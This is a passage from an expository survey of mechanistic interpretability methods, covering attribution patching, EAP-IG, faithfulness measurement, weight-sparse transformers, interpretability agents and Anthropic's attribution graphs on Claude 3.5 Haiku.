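ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace these runs with an estimate. If an edge carries the vector e on the clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one, and m is the metric, then the effect of corrupting that edge is roughly

m(do(edge = e′) | x) − m(x) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

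with the gradient taken on the clean run. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which treats the metric as a straight line in the edge's activation. For example, if the edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, 3), the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1. Corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.

The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges there are. The forward passes give every e on the clean prompt and every e′ on the corrupted prompt. The backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives all the gradients. A component's input is the sum of everything that arrives along its edges, so all the edges into that input share one gradient. Scoring each edge then takes only a dot product. EAP keeps the edges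 with the largest absolute scores.

In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were only weakly related to the effects measured by patching (R² = 0.27), and they conclude that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. Yet EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. It can tolerate large errors in individual values because it only has to separate a few hundred important edges from 30,000 unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues also point out that circuits found by people are an imperfect standard, and that a method can only be checked against them on tasks somebody has already explained. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain, which did better than EAP alone.

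### When the slope is flat

Like other gradient estimates, EAP misses an effect when the dose-response curve is flat at the clean activation. Suppose an edge carries a number s, and the logit difference contains the term min(s, 1), which stops growing once s reaches 1. If s is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, corrupting the edge lowers the term from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the slope at s = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

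Edge attribution patching (EAP) cannot score any edge when the metric is KL divergence from the unmodified model. On the unmodified run, that divergence is at its minimum, zero, so every gradient is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, correct this by averaging gradients over several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the corrupted prompt z′ and the clean prompt z in m steps:

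score = (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂e, evaluated at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m

Here L is the loss, for instance the negative of the logit difference. They use m = 5. If s in the example rises evenly with the blend, its values at the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope of min(s, 1) is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated change in the logit difference is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still short of −1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. More steps would bring the estimate closer.

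Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured the faithfulness of each circuit on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts. The methods differed most on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"). EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given high scores to edges leaving certain heads but included no edges into those heads, and a head without clean input contributes nothing. It had also scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP too low, though the behaviour needs that edge. On naming the country for a capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.

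The Mary sentences were an exception. With the logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG is therefore better than EAP on most of these tasks and no worse on the others, but it cannot fully replace patching. It does not consistently estimate individual effects better than EAP, and its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges correctly.

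Hanna and colleagues also argue against judging a method by how many components its circuits share with a published one, because a circuit can share most of its components with another and still lack a connection that matters. They compared a circuit for completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems" to a circuit for naming a capital's country. The two shared 58% of their combined components. The gems circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the gems task.

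### Adding positions, and learning to search

In these methods an edge is either in the circuit or out of it for the whole prompt. The circuit for the Mary sentences is more specific, since its duplicate token heads matter at the second "John". Haklay, Orgad and colleagues extended EAP in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) to score each edge separately at each position. They first divided the prompts into labelled spans, such as "second name", because positions do not line up between sentences of different lengths, and they let a language model propose the labels. Their circuits balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits that ignored position.

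All these searches start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trains a small network to search, using reinforcement learning on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small. At each step the network receives the list of remaining edges and the faithfulness of the remaining graph, then cuts a batch of edges, cuts every edge leaving one component, or stops. It is rewarded for each edge removed and heavily penalised if faithfulness falls below a target. With its parameters frozen, the trained network found circuits for seven behaviours outside its training set, with faithfulness scores from 0.83 to nearly 1. Eighty further training rounds on each new behaviour improved most of these circuits.

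Against the older methods, it did less well. Khadka looked for the smallest circuit each could find with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. He ran EAP-IG with two metrics, and the table gives the better result:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (model runs) | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges (model runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
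| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | target missed with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |
| Capital of a country | target missed, best 0.72 (5,171) | 3,000 | 650, at 0.89 (2,364) |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of ten behaviours. EAP-IG, which needs no more runs after computing its scores, did well where a behaviour depends on a few edges and badly where it is spread across many. MechRL's run counts exclude the extra training on each new behaviour (about 40,000 runs) and the original training (about 600,000 runs), and Khadka claims no overall reduction in runs.

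His evidence that the learned search does more than reproduce its starting material is mixed. MechRL searches only the 3,000 candidate edges that EAP-IG selects from the full graph. It does choose well among them, since on nine of ten behaviours its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring edges. The circuits also contained nearly all the components that earlier studies had named, for instance 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. But a circuit of 480 edges in a graph of 158 nodes can involve a large share of the network, so finding the known heads in it is little evidence about the rest of the circuit.

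### A score belongs to a circuit and a test

Such comparisons are valid only if faithfulness is measured the same way each time. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define the test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, which replacement value to use, at which token positions, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. In their table of seven well-known studies, no two made the same six choices.

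Two ways of checking that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour can give different results. A researcher can run the clean prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the clean activations of the circuit's components. In the first test, clean information can reach the answer only along the circuit's edges. In the second, each restored component sends its clean output to every later component, including those that the circuit does not connect it to. A circuit with the right heads but the wrong connections could therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

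Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation defines the task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with an average over sentences of the same template preserves the template's grammar, so the circuit only has to pick the name. Replacing them with zeros requires the circuit to handle the grammar too. An algorithm that searches for the best circuit will return different circuits under these two tests, and neither is wrong. The 87% figure for Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit.

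Two projects have tried to make the standards more uniform. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the informal criteria into statistical tests of whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has superfluous parts. Of the six circuits tested, the ones built into a network by design met the criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met them only to varying degrees.

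The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) tests circuit discovery methods on the same tasks and models, with the same ablation, and scores them over a range of circuit sizes instead of at one chosen size. One score measures how well a circuit performs the task, and the other measures how closely it matches the full model's behavior, including the model's counterproductive parts. The best results came from attribution methods such as EAP-IG and from methods that use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The shared setup makes the methods comparable, but the ranking holds only for this benchmark.

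### One circuit from two tasks

Discovery methods average each edge's score over all the prompts in a dataset, so a circuit can include edges that no single prompt uses together. Suppose one edge has an effect of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, while a second edge has the reverse pattern. Both edges average 0.5, and both enter the circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately created this situation with two unrelated tasks, adding numbers ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, to find one circuit for each task and one for an even mixture of the two. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges.

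| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, so the model appears to handle the tasks differently. The mixed circuit does at least as well as each separate circuit on its own task and is no larger. It can do both tasks because it combines edges from the two circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. A researcher who looked only at the mixed circuit's score and size could not tell that it is two circuits combined. Rai and colleagues found similar results in two other models and with two other discovery methods.

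A dataset for what people consider a single task may unintentionally contain the same kind of mixture as one that combines arithmetic with boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or in the passive instead of the active voice, and found a circuit for each variant. They tested pairs of circuits on each other's prompts. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. For indirect object identification, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

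These figures probably overstate the number of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that when a circuit transfers in only one direction, one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. Their allowance for noise also covers the choice of test prompts, but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and they include variants of the Mary sentences in all three models.

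High faithfulness shows that a circuit's edges suffice for the prompts in a dataset, but the mixture experiment shows that those edges may not work together on any one prompt. Calling the circuit "the mechanism" for a task implies that they do. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts with similar edge scores, then averaging the scores and searching for a circuit within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since prompts' scores can differ even when the mechanism is the same.

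### How much of a score is luck?

A faithfulness score is an average over a sample of prompts, and researchers often check it while they are still collecting data. This makes the usual error bars unreliable. A 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the sample size was fixed in advance. If someone checks after every hundred prompts and stops as soon as the score looks good, the interval misses more often, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading score.

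Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ = 0.05 among all possible sample sizes. Size n receives

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n prompts extends √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n) to either side of the observed average. After 2,000 prompts this is 0.07. A more elaborate version narrows it to about 0.005 when the scores vary little. The guarantee still holds if testing stops early, and it also holds for a deliberate search for failures if the weights are corrected.

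Asiaee applied this to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the Mary sentences. A circuit's score was the share of the logit difference restored by putting its heads' clean activations into the corrupted run. The 3-head circuit, made up of the name movers, scored 0.964, and the 13-head circuit scored 0.972. With the narrower intervals, 110 prompts were enough to certify that the 3-head circuit scored above 0.90.

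The measurement is precise, but it does not show that three heads explain the task, because the clean activations of the name movers already contain the results of the earlier heads' computation. The same is true of the neuron that completes "Nobel Peace". Asiaee says explicitly that the method estimates a chosen quantity and cannot show whether it was the right quantity.

Another of his experiments shows how much that choice matters. He shrank one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to 256. Then, in both the original and the smaller network, he replaced some of the remaining units' values with their values on another image. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A certificate of their agreement at 10% would therefore not apply at 50%.

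The intervals also take the circuit as given, although the search for it depends on a sample too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the edges EAP-IG selects can change substantially when researchers draw different prompts from the same task or alter the method's settings. A circuit's score can therefore have a tight interval even though the next sample might produce a quite different circuit.

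### Training a network to have small circuits

The difficulties so far concern networks that were not trained to be interpretable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level.

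The resulting circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict text equally well. Some are small enough to read in full. To close a string in Python, a model has to repeat whichever quotation mark opened it, single or double. In one sparse model, a neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

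Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model larger at a given level of sparsity improves the trade-off between ability and simplicity. The method has only early results for existing models, obtained by training a sparse model to stand in for parts of an ordinary one. A small circuit in a sparse model shows that a transformer can solve a task that way, but not that GPT-2 or any model in use does so.

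### Agents that explain circuits

Every search described so far produces a list of edges or components, but somebody still has to work out what they do. Haklay and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to do this. For six published circuits, the agent received the list of components and 20 prompts. It could inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens, write new prompts and run activation patching. For each component, it proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments, read the results and repeated this until it settled on a description, which took 14 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and a second language model, GPT-5, judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

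The agent often agreed with the human researchers, though seldom perfectly. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results, some from randomly chosen patches, and asked for a description in a single pass. Either being free to design experiments helped little on these tasks, or comparing final answers cannot show how it helped.

Claude may also have memorised the answers. To check, Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for indirect object identification without giving it any data. It listed heads by layer and number, with their roles. Its S-inhibition and induction heads match the published groups exactly, but its list of duplicate token heads includes two that do not belong there. The problem would have been easy to overlook during the analysis itself, because Claude did not mention recognising the task and most of its descriptions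 avoided the published terms. One description from the single-pass system did reveal prior knowledge, by using the term "name mover" for head 9.9. For some other tasks, Claude showed no sign of recalling the paper but could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts.

To test whether the agent, Claude, used its evidence at all, the experimental results were mixed with shuffled versions of themselves. Accuracy hardly changed when the shuffled share was 70% or less, but dropped sharply above that. If Claude had only been reciting from memory, shuffling should not have affected accuracy, so memory alone does not explain its performance. It is less clear why accuracy held steady up to 70%. Claude may have fallen back on what it already knew, or the real pattern may still have been detectable despite the noise.

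The test that swaps the weights of two heads can judge the agent's groups without needing published groups for comparison, although a model that simply recalled the published groups would still score well. On the Mary circuit, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and those of the single-pass system −0.08, compared with 0.21 for the published groups and −0.28 for random ones, so the agent's groups capture some of the structure. The test covers only which heads belong together, not whether the agent correctly describes what they do. Opus 4.1 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one may well run better experiments, but it will also have been trained on more of the literature used to test such agents.

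## What do attribution graphs show inside a large model?

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads and MLP layers, each of which may have several unrelated functions. Attribution graphs have smaller nodes that are easier to label. Most nodes are features active on the one prompt being studied, and the edges show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

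Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known version of the method, building on 2024 work by Dunefsky and colleagues, and developed it on an 18-layer research model. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

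### Features that stand in for neurons

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation h from a few active parts:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + b′

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The function σ sets small values to zero. Features usually far outnumber the dimensions of h, but training penalises active features, so nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Many active features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a particular word.

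A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. To link a feature before an MLP block to a feature after it, a researcher has to go through the block's neurons, where the contributions of separate features may not sum to the output. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, s + t − 3), where s and t are the strengths of two features and both equal 2. The output is 1. Removing either feature lowers it to 0, so each appears to contribute 1, which makes their combined contribution twice the actual output.

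A transcoder has the same two steps as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the neurons. Each feature still stays at zero below a threshold, but the input it compares with that threshold is a sum that researchers can split exactly between its sources.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. In this version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x(ℓ) be the stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the real output of the MLP there. The transcoder computes feature activations a(ℓ) and a reconstruction ŷ(ℓ):

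a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The matrix D(1→ℓ) contains what each layer-1 feature writes to layer ℓ. Training minimises

L = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

The first sum runs over layers and measures the reconstruction error. The second runs over all features, where a is a feature's activation and ‖d‖ is the norm of its concatenated output vectors. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of this penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, no feature can add more than λ to the loss, however active it is. A feature with a c‖d‖a value of 3 adds 0.995λ, while three features with a value of 1 each add 2.28λ in total. The penalty therefore favours a few strongly active features over many weak ones.

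The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which, on average, 88 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

### A copy that is exact on one prompt

A replacement model is the original network with every MLP output replaced by its reconstruction. With the largest transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than a random sample because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the two models still clearly differ. Errors build up because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on inputs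 from the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues remove these differences for a particular prompt by building a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the error y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) at every layer and position. The local model keeps the recorded weights and factors fixed and adds each error back as a constant. For example, if an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder reconstructs (2.5, 1.2), the local model adds (0.5, −0.2).

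On that prompt, the local model's activations and outputs now all match the original model's exactly. This doesn't show that the transcoder is right, because adding the errors would produce the same match with any transcoder, even an untrained one. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. Once a researcher changes an activation, the two models can respond differently. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which they respond alike.

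### Drawing and pruning the graph

The main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with the single token "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

The graph for this prompt has a node for each active feature at each position, for each input token, for each error term and for the likely outputs. Since the attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

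A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a virtual weight. To calculate this weight, Ameisen and colleagues follow what the source writes along every path through the residual stream and the attention heads, and take its dot product with the vector that the target reads.

Suppose a source in layer 3 has an activation of 4 and writes (0.5, 0) to layer 3 and (0.25, 0.5) to layer 4. A target in layer 5 at the same position reads along (1, −0.5). The two writes sum to (0.75, 0.5), so the virtual weight, ignoring attention and normalisation, is (0.75, 0.5) · (1, −0.5) = 0.5. The edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If edges of 1.5 and −0.5 also reach the target, its value before the threshold is 3. A source at an earlier position can reach the target only through attention heads, and the weight of each path includes the heads' fixed attention weights.

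Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. A node's influence on the answer is the total strength of all paths between them, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "say DAG" features supply 0.7 of the answer's input, and a "Digital" feature supplies half of theirs, that path contributes 0.35 to the influence of "Digital". With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, one calculation gives the sum over paths of every length:

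B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, while the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. The 20% is a share of influence within the graph, and they did not measure it by deleting the other nodes from the model itself. Influence is also calculated from absolute values, so two paths that cancel each other both count in full.

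A similar prompt about an "International Advanced Security Group" shows the trade-off. Completeness here is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens. Input from error nodes and pruned nodes lowers it.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence that can be traced back to input tokens instead of ending at an error node.

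Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into supernodes. For example, the word "Digital" activates three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so researchers put them in one supernode.

The simplified graph has three main paths. "Digital" features activate features for saying D as the first letter of the completion, "Analytics" features activate those for A as the second, and "Group" features activate those for G as the third. These letter features lead to "say DAG" features and to the output. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym that already begins with N. The word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, an effect the graph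 can't show.

### What a perturbation can confirm

To test the graph, they multiplied the activations of one group of features in the original model by −1, which goes further than removing the features, and measured the effect on the other groups and the output. Suppressing the features for a word reduced the activity of the features for its letter, and the "say DA_" features fell when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed. Suppressing the "say _A" group, which has only one feature compared with six for "say D_", hardly affected the answer at this strength but did have an effect at a factor of −5.

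The way the intervention works guarantees part of this agreement. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its vectors at each layer during a run could count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause some of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model recompute only the MLPs after the range. Attention weights stay fixed throughout. For features within the range, the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge.

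Suppose that, according to the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. Suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so it is more informative to see whether C and the answer fall too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important check. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects. However, researchers usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which biases the results in the graph's favour.

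Two broader tests give mixed results. In the first, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some of that correlation is presumably also automatic, since the ablations covered a range of three layers.

The second test compared the local replacement model with the original after the same perturbation. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The gap grew much larger over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local model can't readjust its normalisation. They conclude that the graphs may be accurate at a coarse level, with good predictions a few layers after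 a change and much worse ones many layers later.

Neither test measures whether the features in a simplified graph would be enough to produce the answer. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure this because their diagrams omit "boring" but necessary features, such as one that activates on arithmetic prompts. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) measured something close to this on the Mary sentences. They selected the most important features on each prompt, ran the replacement model with only those, and scored faithfulness on a scale from 0 (the corrupted prompt) to 1 (the full model).

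| Features kept per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

These results come from their best method, which also accounts for features that matter only in combination. For Gemma, the standard deviation was between 0.40 and 0.46. The transcoders' own errors may explain part of the shortfall. Still, 200 features are already hard for a person to follow, and they recover only about half of the behaviour. On the same task, 26 heads in GPT-2 small recovered 87%, although the models and tests differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

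### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The research on factual recall left open how a model answers a question that requires two facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

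In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features both promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" reduced the activity of "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

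In the most convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They found the "California" features on a matching prompt about Oakland, then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Such a specific change, like a patch turning "Berlin" into "Paris", indicates that the features carry information about which state is meant and that later steps can use it. Some other swaps, in which the new features didn't represent a US state, needed stronger activations.

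Researchers have since produced similar graphs for other models. In a joint report by five research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe both the step through Texas and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google that is much weaker than Haiku. They also point out that such a graph traces only one run, so it can show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt but doesn't explain how the model stores facts in general.

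### Choosing the rhyme before the line

A language model outputs one token at a time, so it might improvise a line until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this when they gave the model Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They traced the word "rabbit" backwards, and an important part of the graph was at the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted "rabbit" itself seven words later. They also contributed to "like" in the middle of the line, through features for making comparisons.

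Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line in "habit" and change the words leading up to it. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only at the line break. This is a useful control, because an intervention that simply made "green" more likely should also have worked closer to the end of the line.

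They then added the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases and usually built a sentence to fit. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One line they list as a success ends in "a timid hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

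"Planning" here means that features for a possible last word are active before the line starts and influence the words that lead to it. The suppression experiment shows that this happened in the carrot poem. The other 25 poems show that the model can use a target word added to its activations, which is weaker evidence that it normally sets one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some planned words.

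### Why most prompts give no clear answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does on its prompt. They think the method would very likely miss important computation in a safety audit, so finding nothing wrong would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

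The largest gap in attribution graphs is that they show what information attention heads moved, but not why the heads attended where they did. For instance, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", induction heads attend to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" before. The graph for Haiku has direct edges from "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but doesn't show the match with "Aunt". Earlier methods could explain this case, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph might count as a step back.

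The problem is worse when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Haiku answered "B" when asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, this answer came from features active on the tokens after that letter. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that were active on correct options and had an effect in interventions, but they had to search for them by hand and could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

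In principle, attention scores can be broken down too. A score is the product of a query and a key, so each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. With 100 active features at each position, one score in one head has 10,000 terms. The five-group report mentions an extension of the method that accounts for attention, though nobody had yet reproduced it on open models. In March 2026, the software described in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues) still kept attention fixed. The paper lists attention attribution as an important next step, citing 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues.

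Error nodes cause a different kind of gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation, so a path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. They could not trace what had activated the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder's training data contains few unusual inputs like this, but they are the ones that someone investigating an attack would most want to understand.

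A graph also shows only active features, but the explanation can be that a feature was inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which seem to be active by default. Features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why these "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so this analysis also needed matched pairs of prompts.

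Finally, features may be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each "say during" feature was active on only some. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Grouping these features by hand helps on a single prompt, but makes it difficult to tell whether another prompt uses the same mechanism.

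### When the transcoder takes a shorter route

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error might compute the MLP outputs differently from the model. This is more likely with a cross-layer transcoder because it can write to many layers, which is also its main advantage.

Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for a prompt that asks for the country that matches Copenhagen, given that Zagreb matches Croatia. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain. The shorter graph is easier to read and less likely to break because of one missing link. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents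 how the answer emerges, though it may correctly show the answer's source.

The training loss can favor such shortcuts. A feature in layer 1 that writes to ten layers adds at most λ to the loss, while ten strongly active features in ten layers add nearly 10λ. If both versions reconstruct the MLP outputs equally well, the loss is lower with the single feature, even when the model repeats the computation ten times. This doesn't mean that every cross-layer feature is misleading. In the comparisons by Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders reproduced the effects of perturbations about equally well, although errors grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest per-layer version.

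Choosing a better training target has proved difficult. In the five-group report, Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further so that the replacement model's outputs matched the original's more closely. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

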